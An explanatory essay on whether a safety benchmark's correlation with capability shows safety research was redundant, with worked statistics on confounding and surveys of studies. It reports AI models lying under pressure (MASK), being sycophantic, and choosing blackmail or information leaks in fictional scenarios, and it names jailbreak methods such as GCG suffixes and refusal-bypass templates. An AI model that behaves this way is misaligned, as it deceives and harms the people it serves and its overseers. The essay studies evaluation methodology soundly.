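# Does a safety benchmark's correlation with capability show that safety research was redundant?

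## The claim that correlation shows redundancy

AI developers and outside researchers test the safety of language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and it gives each model one score so people can compare models. Most benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) distinguishes these from safety benchmarks, which assess a model's potential to cause harm. Some safety benchmarks check whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and others check whether it stereotypes people or helps with a crime.

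*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of language models on safety and capability benchmarks and found that the more capable models tended to get safer scores on around half of the safety benchmarks. It does not follow that the safety scores would have risen anyway as developers built bigger models and that the research behind them added nothing.

The finding rests on a rank correlation. Ren and colleagues combine each model's results on many general benchmarks into a single capabilities score. They then rank a panel (a set of models) by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two orders match. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. Because they orient every safety benchmark so that higher is safer, a positive capabilities correlation means that the more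 capable models in the panel tend to look safer.

A hypothetical refusal benchmark contains a few hundred requests for help with hacking, fraud and the like, and gives a model a point for each one it refuses. Larger chat models score higher on it. Ren and colleagues found a capabilities correlation of 0.55 among chat models on a real benchmark of this kind, the MITRE task of CyberSecEval 2, which measures refusal to help with cyberattacks. Each chat model began as a base model, which has been pretrained on a huge body of text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests. In post-training, which covers all later training, the developer tunes the model on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its own answers, and examples of requests it should refuse.

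### The argument and its assumptions

Applied to the refusal benchmark, the argument for redundancy runs like this:

1. Across released chat models, refusal scores rise with capability.
2. So capability produces the refusal scores.
3. So the scores would have risen without safety research.
4. So the safety research was redundant.

The observation that refusal scores rise with capability may be correct, but it rests on the assumption that the panel is a fair sample of the models being discussed. Patterns across a handful of models can disappear when more are included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks for AI agents across seven models, but it was gone when they looked at 18.

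Concluding that capability produces higher safety scores because the two rise together takes the further assumption that the correlation isn't due to a confounder, a third factor that influences both. The obvious candidate is developer effort, meaning the staff, data, compute and testing that a developer spends on a model's safety behaviour. A company that can afford the largest training runs can plausibly also afford more people to write refusal examples and attack the model before release. Its models would then score highest on both measures even if capability had no effect on refusals. Post-training is another candidate. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, work on improving capabilities increasingly concentrates on post-training, which is also where developers teach models to refuse.

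Even if there is no confounder and capability does raise refusal scores, it may do so only in models trained to refuse. A stronger model might learn more from the same thousand training examples, and might recognise a disguised request that a weaker model would miss. Capability would then be a true cause of the higher scores, but the scores would still fall sharply without the examples. The claim that scores would have risen without safety research therefore holds only if capability has the same effect in models that never got the training. The MITRE task gives some reason to doubt this, because the correlation among base models was −0.25, meaning that the more capable models tended to do slightly worse before post-training. This evidence is limited because the base and chat panels were different sets of models and post-training changes far more than refusals.

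The last step has its own problems. Research is redundant if the same safety results would have arrived at about the same time without it. If scores would have risen only half as far without the research, or three years later, it was not redundant. The last step also treats one score as a measure of everything the research achieved, and a single refusal score is weak evidence for that. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, reports that tests labeled "refusal" often rank the same models differently, with correlations that are frequently near zero or negative. The paper does not attribute this to flaws in the tests, since refusal may well have several dimensions. If it does, progress on one dimension tells us little about the others.

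### Three questions that the argument runs together

A correlation across released models shows only how scores vary between models, while redundancy is a claim about what would have happened without the research. Inferring redundancy from the correlation depends on what a safety technique does to a single model, but the argument includes no measurement of that effect.

For the effect of a technique on one model, statisticians have a standard tool in potential outcomes, a framework that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 for randomised experiments and Donald Rubin later extended to data from outside experiments. Give each model two scores on the refusal benchmark. Y(1) is its score with refusal training. Y(0) is the score that the same model would have got had the developer done whatever it would otherwise have done, say ordinary instruction tuning with no refusal examples. Then

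technique effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

The difficulty is that a model either got the training or did not. If it did, we observe Y(1), and Y(0) remains a score that the model would have had. With invented figures for three chat models, all of which got the training:

| Chat model | Y(1), observed | Y(0) in case A, unobserved | Y(0) in case B, unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 59 | 30 |
| Medium | 75 | 74 | 20 |
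| Large | 90 | 90 | 10 |

In case A the training has almost no effect. It adds a point to the small and medium models and nothing to the large one, so the scores rise with size because of scaling. In case B the training adds 30, 55 and 80 points. Without it the scores would have fallen with size, because a stronger model is better at carrying out a harmful request. The observed column is the same in both cases, so the correlation is exactly 1 in both. The released models' scores therefore can't show which case is true, however carefully the correlation is calculated.

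Rank correlation also doesn't change when every developer adopts a technique that helps every model equally, however large the effect. If the training had added exactly 30 points to every model's score, the models would rank in the same order as without it.

The missing column should hold the scores of the chat models that developers would have released without refusal training. Base models' scores are a poor substitute, because a developer that skipped refusal training is unlikely to have released the raw base model. Comparisons that change the safety training but keep the same model give better evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than capability scaling alone would predict. Such results are evidence about the effect of a safety technique, which a correlation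 with capabilities cannot provide.

Even a perfect measurement of a technique's effect would not show whether the research behind it was redundant. In case B, refusal training adds 80 points to the large model. If a second laboratory was about to publish the same method, the first laboratory's project gave the world those 80 points only a few months earlier. The project made a much larger difference if nobody else was close. The counterfactual value of research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating that value requires reasoning about rival researchers, commercial pressure and timing, which benchmark scores don't measure.

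### What Ren and colleagues claim

Ren and colleagues mainly claim that when a safety benchmark correlates highly with capabilities, a developer can misrepresent a capability gain as a safety gain. The developer could train a larger model, see its "safety" score rise, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to report the capabilities correlation of any new safety benchmark and to work on problems that scaling will not solve. They do not argue that the correlation shows safety research was redundant.

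The paper says that developers can raise scores on many of these benchmarks simply by making models more capable, which is close to saying that capability produces the scores. Khoja (2024), a co-author, presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in a post titled *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A commenter there suggested that more capable models might simply have had more safety work, since they came out later. A co-author agreed that nobody should read the correlations as causal, and called them a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist.

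A passage in the version of the paper published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, counts against the claim of redundancy. Ren and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, with making toxicity fall as models scale up, which had been difficult with pretraining and instruction tuning. On that view, a high correlation can be an achievement of safety research, and they recommend that new safety methods aim to raise it. They do call additional work on a benchmark unnecessary once its correlation is high enough, but that claim is about future work, not research already done.

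Two passages come closer to judging past research. The conference lists the paper under another title, *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*, and in the abstract there, Ren and colleagues ask whether the effort of designing new benchmarks "is wasteful". The question is about benchmark design, not safety techniques, and it does not appear in the abstract published in the proceedings. The second, harsher passage is about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues describe many of its methods as repackaged ways of improving general capability. That is a serious charge against the field, but the charge is that its work was mislabeled. They do not claim in either passage that the same results would have arrived without the research.

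Other summaries vary in how closely they keep to this. The *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the paper's authors work, keeps the hedge that higher scores "might actually reflect" capability improvements. *The Sweet Lesson* accurately paraphrases the paper as advice to aim at problems that scaling has not already solved. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) is accurate in its introduction, which says that safety scores track capability scaling and that this leaves open the possibility of safetywashing. Its next section says the scores track capability "rather than techniques that uniquely reduce risk". That wording compares capability with techniques, which a correlation between two sets of scores does not do. Vaccaro and colleagues want better measures of harm and do not object to safety research, so this is probably just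 loose phrasing, but it turns a correlation into a causal claim.

### Two senses of "safetywashing"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "safetywashing", which has two senses. Ren and colleagues use it to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. The older sense concerns public relations. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing. He applied it to people and companies that misleadingly portray their projects as friendlier to AI alignment than they are. His main example is the oil company Chevron, which by his account spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl was probably not the first to use the term, since a commenter remembered it from AI ethics circles in 2018.

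The two senses overlap, since Ren and colleagues list public relations among the sources of safetywashing, along with the wish to please grantmakers and the habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research. But an accusation in one sense is poor evidence for an accusation in the other. A refusal technique can work even if a company advertises it for cynical reasons, and Scholl grants that greenwashing often does real environmental good. A sincere team can also report a truthfulness score that rose only because its model got bigger.

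A high capabilities correlation does not discredit every paper that uses the benchmark, either, because much depends on what the paper holds constant. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to answers and the answers that turn out to be right. Researchers use it to study calibration, meaning whether a model that is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues call the score highly misleading for studying calibration across different models, where it mostly tracks accuracy, but they accept that it may isolate calibration effectively for comparing techniques on a single model.

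The same applies to the refusal benchmark. If a team trains one copy of a model with new refusal data and another without it, and reports both scores, model size cannot explain the difference. Ren and colleagues doubt that teams keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on robustness to corrupted inputs, where early work used metrics that controlled for capability and later work moved away from them. That is a good reason to design benchmarks that are harder to misuse, but it does not invalidate the results of teams that kept the model fixed.

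## How the correlation is calculated and what was found

Ren and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark, and they calculate one number for each safety benchmark. The table below uses five chat models and five benchmarks, all invented. The first three columns are capability benchmarks, the next is the capabilities score calculated from them, and the last two are safety benchmarks.

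| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Common sense | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Toxicity avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 76 | −1.77 | 35 | 90.2 |
| B | 30 | 55 | 72 | −1.54 | 30 | 90.1 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 74 | 0.09 | 40 | 90.3 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 80 | 1.12 | 55 | 90.5 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 78 | 2.10 | 50 | 90.4 |

The maths scores span 40 points and the common-sense scores only 8, so differences in maths scores would almost entirely determine how models rank on a sum of the raw scores. Ren and colleagues therefore standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every column a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Model D's scores of 50, 60 and 80 become 0.71, 0 and 1.41, because D is somewhat above average at maths, average on knowledge and the best of the five at common sense.

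Principal component analysis then gives each column a weight. It chooses the weights that spread the models out as far as possible along a single scale, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component, or PC1. Benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others get more weight. In the example, maths and knowledge order the models almost identically (their correlation is 0.9), while common sense correlates less with maths (0.6) and knowledge (0.3). The weights are 0.66 for maths, 0.59 for knowledge and 0.46 for common sense.

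A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its standardised scores, which is the same as projecting its row of the table onto PC1. For model D,

0.66 × 0.71 + 0.59 × 0 + 0.46 × 1.41 = 1.12.

Zero is the average of the panel, so the score is relative and would change if other models joined the table.

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* asked why the paper uses the component instead of a plain average. A co-author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that discriminate better between models, but suspected that plain averages would give very similar results. The choice makes little difference in the example, where equal weights would tie A and B and leave the other three in the same places.

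The last step compares two rankings. From least to most capable, the models run A, B, C, D, E. From least to most truthful they run B, A, C, E, D, so four of the five sit one place away from their capability rank. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. When no scores tie, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 4, so the truthfulness benchmark has a capabilities correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

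### The real panel

Ren and colleagues ran this calculation on 26 open chat models and, separately, on 27 open base models. The models come from the Gemma, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Falcon, Yi, Qwen1.5, DeepSeek and DBRX families. Among the chat models, the capabilities score runs from −7.56, for a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B. The score depends on more than size. Llama 3 8B scores 1.10, almost as high as the 1.21 of Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

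Ren and colleagues leave closed models out of the main analysis, partly because they had trouble calculating the probabilities that those models assign to possible answers. In an appendix, they add OpenAI's GPT-4o using a version of the score based on ten benchmarks, and it scores clearly above every open model in the panel.

The full score draws on 12 benchmarks. They include maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), medical exam questions (MedQA), knowledge across many subjects (MMLU), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and several tests of common sense. The first component explains 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, compared with 74% in the invented example. Strictly, these percentages refer to variance in the models' ranks. As Ren and colleagues explain in the NeurIPS version, they derive the weights from rank correlations between benchmarks because the ordinary Pearson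 correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is sensitive to outliers. (The invented scores are evenly spaced, so both methods give the same weights there.)

A single capabilities score therefore captures most of the difference in capability between these models, but it correlates more strongly with some benchmarks than with others. Among the chat models, its correlation is 89.7% with MedQA but only 61.5% with MATH. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 61.5% means 0.615.

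They also correlate each safety score with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Where they found no published figure, they estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

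This compute correlation doesn't depend on anyone's choice of capability benchmarks, but it is a less independent check than it looks. Compute and the capabilities score put the models in nearly the same order (their correlation is 96.5% among base models and similarly strong among chat models), so a safety benchmark that correlates strongly with one will also correlate strongly with the other. A benchmark's two correlations differ noticeably only when both are weak. For example, CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, has a capabilities correlation of 28.5% and a compute correlation of 2.8%.

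### Results for the chat models

These are results from both ends of the range, plus two from the middle (Discrim-Eval and GCG jailbreaks). In every row, a higher score counts as safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a higher score | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
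| TruthfulQA MC1 | Choosing the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers in a conversation that another model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting an attack that appends optimised text to a harmful request | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
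| WMDP biosecurity | Wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues include QuALITY in their list of safety benchmarks because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight.

They give two comparisons to show what counts as a high correlation. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average across the chat models. The maths scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low.

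The 67.5% is a rather low standard for comparison because it relates one benchmark to another single benchmark, whereas the table relates each benchmark to a composite of 12, in which the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. A stricter comparison is with the 12 capability benchmarks' own correlations with the capabilities score. These average 83%, partly because each benchmark is itself part of the score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA, at the top of the table, still correlate more closely with the score than four of the 12 do. Ren and colleagues also call the 62.1% correlation high for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, but among the 12 only MATH has a lower correlation.

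The 40% threshold also happens to be close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance. With 26 independent models and no real relationship, a rank correlation would fall above 0.39 or below −0.39 about one time in 20. The −28.4% for GCG jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of a trend. This test is lenient, because the models are not independent. Eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

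The strongest correlations, positive and negative, mostly come from tests of what a model knows or understands, such as QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA. WMDP is also such a test, but Ren and colleagues invert its scores because ignorance is the safe result. They say its correlation is obviously negative. The −87.5% correlation shows only that larger models know more of the relevant science, not that they are more willing to help with a biological weapon.

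Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction within machine ethics, between benchmarks of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, and benchmarks of a model's tendencies, such as sycophancy. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. MT-Bench supports this warning, since it rates whole conversations and still has a 78.7% correlation with capability.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

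Ranks discard the level of the scores, as the example of a uniform 30-point gain showed. In a real case, Ren and colleagues found that the calibration gap between models' confidence and their accuracy was 11.5% larger on average in chat models than in base models, yet the gap's correlation with accuracy did not change much. They also point out that scaling won't completely solve some of the benchmarks that correlate highly with capability, even though scores on them will improve.

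A rank correlation also ignores the slope, which is the number of points a benchmark gains per unit of capabilities score. In the invented table, the models rank in the same order on truthfulness and toxicity avoidance, so both benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8. But truthfulness gains about 5.6 points per unit, while toxicity avoidance gains about 0.08. Scaling could therefore easily explain a larger model's 5-point gain in truthfulness, but a 5-point gain in toxicity avoidance would need some other explanation.

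Slope does appear in the paper. A diagram marks benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high slope as the ones open to safetywashing, and the text describes ETHICS as having a high slope. The paper gives few figures for it, however, and a commenter on the forum post found the pairing confusing. In a linear regression,

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capabilities scores).

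A reader who already knows the correlation therefore learns from the slope only how widely the scores vary. (The formula uses the Pearson correlation, so it holds only roughly for the paper's rank correlations.) The commenter suggested reporting the variance of the safety scores directly. Alternatively, the paper could report only the slope, since it measures how much a benchmark's score rises with capability, and a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if its score rises a lot.

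A co-author largely accepted this, writing that the team had not thought closely about which measure was better and had focused on correlations to have one standardised metric for every benchmark. The co-author said variance was the more natural way to express the point about slope. If a benchmark's scores barely differ between weak and strong models, targeted safety work will probably produce larger gains than scaling does, and a capability improvement could not hide them. The co-author thought this was usually true in practice but definitely not always.

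The slope is more useful than the correlation for assessing the claim that safety research was redundant, because that claim is that scaling would have produced the same scores, and the slope measures how many points scores rise with capability. If scaling adds only a tenth of a point on a benchmark, the result cannot support the claim, however high the correlation.

Neither figure shows what causes the correlation, and its sign could easily flip. Developers can use unlearning, a kind of training that removes selected knowledge from a model. Another commenter in the same thread argued that if future models had hazardous biology removed this way, WMDP would start to show a positive correlation. Greater capability would still bring more knowledge of biology, but the developers' decision would have changed the correlation.

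### Newer models

The models in the panel date from 2023 and 2024, and a benchmark's correlation can change as models improve, so the percentages in the table may not hold for newer models. TruthfulQA is the best-documented case. In early tests, larger models did worse on it because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, and scores began to rise with size only among still larger models. Ren and his co-authors predicted in their forum post that sycophancy would follow the same path. Several studies have since compared safety with capability in newer models, but they use simpler measures of capability than the 12-benchmark component, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

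Richard Ren, who also led the *Safetywashing* paper, returned to truthfulness the following year in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The paper separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA does not distinguish. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true, and honest if it says what it believes. Each of the 1,500 test items has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement, and neutral questions about the same fact. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if it contradicts that belief under pressure, and its honesty score is the share of items on which it does not lie.

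Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, training compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. The accuracy correlation is close to TruthfulQA's correlation with compute in the older panel, which fits the earlier paper's argument that TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy.

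Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot count as lying about it. Ren and colleagues report that consistent beliefs become more common with scale, so small models may score as more honest partly because they have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict. Still, large models differ widely, with Grok 2 lying on 63% of items and Llama 3.1 405B on 28%. The MASK paper attributes high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning rather than to pretraining alone. That is plausible, but the correlation by itself shows only that models trained with more compute were not more honest in this panel.

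Results are also mixed for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone, at 684 moments where safety was at stake, and split their performance into separate rates. General capability had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with one rate and 0.239 with another. Eight models are far too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and the paper presents both only as descriptions of those eight. Wang and colleagues used a larger panel of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measured capability with two knowledge tests, and also found that the correlation varied with the safety metric.

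*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents tend towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity. It found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety, with capability measured by the model's rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). *Safetywashing* counted that same rating as a safety benchmark, under alignment, so the division of benchmarks into capability and safety is partly a matter of choice.

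*PropensityBench* presents the weak correlation as a sign that making models more capable does not in itself make them safer. The correlation does not show this, just as a strong correlation would not show that safety research was redundant. It could be near zero because greater capability makes agents more dangerous but the developers of the strongest models do enough safety work to cancel the effect, or because greater capability makes agents safer but commercial pressure cancels that effect.

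Comparing models from a single developer removes some of these possibilities. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores 15 recent models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm, gives no correlation coefficient but does make such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm avoidance. These gaps are small, and differences between companies cannot explain them, though differences in how the developer trained each model could.

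## Developer effort that rises with capability

In a panel that mixes developers, differences between companies can by themselves produce a correlation between capability and safety scores if the developers of more capable models also do more safety work. One reason to expect this is that the richest developers can afford both. Another is that a developer training a model today can choose from more published safety methods than a developer three years ago could. Models also became more capable over those years, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that general capability correlates strongly with both release date and training compute. Newer models could therefore score higher on capability and safety even if no developer had raised its safety budget.

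Ren and colleagues also report how safety benchmark scores correlate with compute, but that correlation has the same problem. Developers who can afford more compute can also afford more safety staff, and the largest training runs tend to be recent.

### The slope that effort leaves behind

Suppose that a model's safety score S depends on its capability C and on developer effort E in a simple linear way:

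S = a + bC + gE + u.

Here a is a constant, b is the number of points a unit of capability adds at fixed effort, and g is the number of points a unit of effort adds at fixed capability. The error u covers everything else and is unrelated to C and E. The claim that capability produces the safety scores is a claim about b.

A researcher who has no figures for effort can only fit a line to S and C. The slope of that line is cov(C, S)/var(C), where var(C) is the variance of capability and cov(C, S) is the covariance, which is positive when models with high C tend to have high S. Substituting the equation for S gives

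cov(C, S) = b var(C) + g cov(C, E),

because a doesn't vary and u is unrelated to C. Dividing by var(C),

fitted slope = b + g × cov(C, E)/var(C).

Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It is zero if effort has no effect on the score, or if effort is unrelated to capability across the panel. (A technique that every developer applies equally doesn't contribute to it, since only differences in effort enter the covariance.)

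Now suppose capability has no effect (b = 0) and g = 1. C and E each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and u has a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted slope is 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The variance of S is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118, and the correlation of S with C is 0.8/1.118, or about 0.72. If all the variables are normally distributed, the rank correlation is slightly lower, at about 0.70. That is a little above the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues use for comparison. Yet training a more capable model with the same effort would not improve safety.

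Other values of b and g can produce similar results:

| Effect of capability (b) | Effect of effort (g) | Standard deviation of u | Fitted slope | Correlation of S with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

In the top row, only developer effort improves safety, and in the middle row only capability does. If the quantities are normally distributed, these two cases produce exactly the same pattern of capability and safety scores, so testing more models would not distinguish them. In the bottom row, capability makes models less safe, but the correlation is still 0.54.

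A developer may also test a more capable model harder because it could do more damage. Capability would then raise safety scores, but only by prompting more safety work, so effort would be a step between the two instead of a confounder. This makes little difference to whether the safety work was redundant, because the scores would still not have risen without it.

### The objection and the reply

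A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised this objection without the algebra. They concluded that the correlation describes how AI progress has gone so far, and that we can learn little from it about the benchmark itself. They also thought researchers could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models with safety interventions. This could work because adding weak models with heavy safety training would reduce cov(C, E) in the formula.

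The co-author who replied granted that the correlations are not causal and wrote that they depend on which capability benchmarks and models are used. The co-author also wrote that the team does not claim the correlations will hold for models trained with new safety techniques, and that an earlier draft of the paper put more weight on model class, meaning the mix of techniques used to produce a model. In the co-author's view, the method makes most sense when all the models come from the same class, or even the same family.

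That advice is sound, because models from one family have probably received similar effort, which brings cov(C, E) close to zero. Ren and colleagues follow it only in part in their published panel. They analyse base and chat models separately, but within each group they deliberately chose varied families to avoid skewing the results towards one architecture. This variety also brings in developers with different resources and priorities.

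### Base models and model families

Comparing base and chat models provides a rough test of the objection. Base models have had no safety post-training, so differences in it cannot explain how they rank. If a benchmark correlates with capability about as strongly among base models as among chat models, safety post-training is probably not the main cause of the correlation.

| Benchmark | Correlation, base models | Correlation, chat models |
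|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| GPQA | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| HarmBench, direct requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |

The objection has little force against QuALITY and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science also used in scalable oversight research. It has some force against TruthfulQA, although most of that correlation is already present in base models. On HarmBench, which scores how often a model fails to carry out harmful requests, more capable base models comply much more often, but this tendency is far weaker among chat models. Post-training is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the figures don't show whether the stronger models got more of it or learned more from the same amount. They also can't rule out differences in effort before post-training,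 such as how carefully a developer filters pretraining text.

Another test uses the model families within the chat panel. One developer released the eight sizes of Qwen1.5 as a series, so effort probably varied little among them. Their capability scores ranged from −7.56 to 2.46, about four-fifths of the whole panel's range.

The published capabilities scores give a rough ceiling on the correlation that effort alone could produce between a safety benchmark and capability. The 26 models fall into nine families, if Llama 2 and Llama 3 count separately and Mixtral belongs with Mistral. About 47% of the variance in the models' capability ranks lies between families, and the rest lies within them. If every model in a family got the same effort, effort could only track the variation between families, so its rank correlation with capability could be at most √0.47, or about 0.69. A safety score that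 depended only on effort and an error term would usually have a lower correlation than that.

On this assumption, effort alone is unlikely to explain the correlations of ETHICS (82.2%) or QuALITY (88.8%), but it could fully explain a weaker one, such as Discrim-Eval's (33.2%). The assumption may well be wrong in some cases. A developer's largest model usually attracts the most attention, so it would be reasonable to test it more thoroughly than a model with half a billion parameters. Effort would then rise with capability within the family too, and the ceiling would be higher.

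### Comparisons within and between developers

Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with newer models. They report that in July 2026 they expanded their panel to 41 models from 12 organisations and gave these models two safety tests. In the misalignment test, a model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The jailbreak test uses 50 forbidden prompts, each under three published templates designed to get around refusals. They measure capability by averaging a model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA.

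Six organisations had at least four models, which was enough to calculate a rank correlation between capability and safety inside each one:

| Organisation | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
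| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

The averages within organisations are near zero, but they give the objection little support because the correlations were weak even before the developer was held constant. Across all organisations, capability had a correlation of −0.16 with misalignment safety and +0.34 with jailbreak safety. Both are close to the averages within organisations, so there is little sign that differences between developers inflated the overall figures in this panel.

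The averages also hide large correlations of opposite sign. More capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to be safer on both tests, while those from Meta, Google and Mistral tended to be less safe on both. Most of these correlations are too uncertain to interpret. With four models, two unrelated rankings will match perfectly or be exactly reversed one time in 12. Small panels can mislead, as the same researchers found when an apparent trade-off vanished after they went from seven models to 18. The positive correlations also don't isolate the effect of capability, because a developer's newer models are usually more capable and may also have had more safety work. Comparing models from one developer therefore deals with the money problem but not the time problem. Comparing different sizes of a single release, such as the Qwen1.5 series, deals with both.

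The audit's evidence on differences between developers is stronger. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks for capability and measured how much of the remaining variation was associated with the organisation, using the seven organisations that had at least three models. On a scale from 0 (the organisation makes no difference) to 1 (it accounts for all the remaining variation), the effect was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreaks. When they left out one organisation at a time, the effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Among three models with nearly equal capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

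Omitted-variable bias arises only if effort affects safety and is related to capability. The gaps between organisations make it plausible that effort affects safety, since something that developers do differently seems to matter a great deal, but they are not evidence that effort is related to capability. If developers of equally capable models differ this much, effort may not follow capability very closely, at least among the models in this panel.

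An organisation's name also captures differences other than safety effort, such as training data, model design and target customers. MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, so part of the organisation effect could come from differences in skills that these tests miss, such as planning or tool use. Some organisations' models also cover only a narrow range. Wang and colleagues therefore make no causal claim and describe the results as specific to the models they tested.

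### Attempts to measure effort

A researcher with a figure for the effort behind each model could include it in the regression and estimate b directly. The figure would have to be good, because a rough one removes only part of the bias. Take the worked case again, in which capability has no effect, and suppose that the researcher has a measure M that equals E plus an unrelated error with the same variance as E. Then var(M) = 2, cov(C, M) = 0.8 and cov(M, S) = 1. The slope on capability after controlling for M is

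[cov(C, S) var(M) − cov(C, M) cov(M, S)] / [var(C) var(M) − cov(C, M)²] = (1.6 − 0.8)/(2 − 0.64) ≈ 0.59.

The estimate was 0.8 without the control and 0.59 with it, but the true value is 0. A researcher could easily mistake the 0.59 for a real effect of capability.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used a very simple measure, ranking six models by how intensive their safety training appeared from public information. From least to most intensive, the order was Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras registered the ranking before testing the models on medical questions, so he could not adjust it to fit the results.

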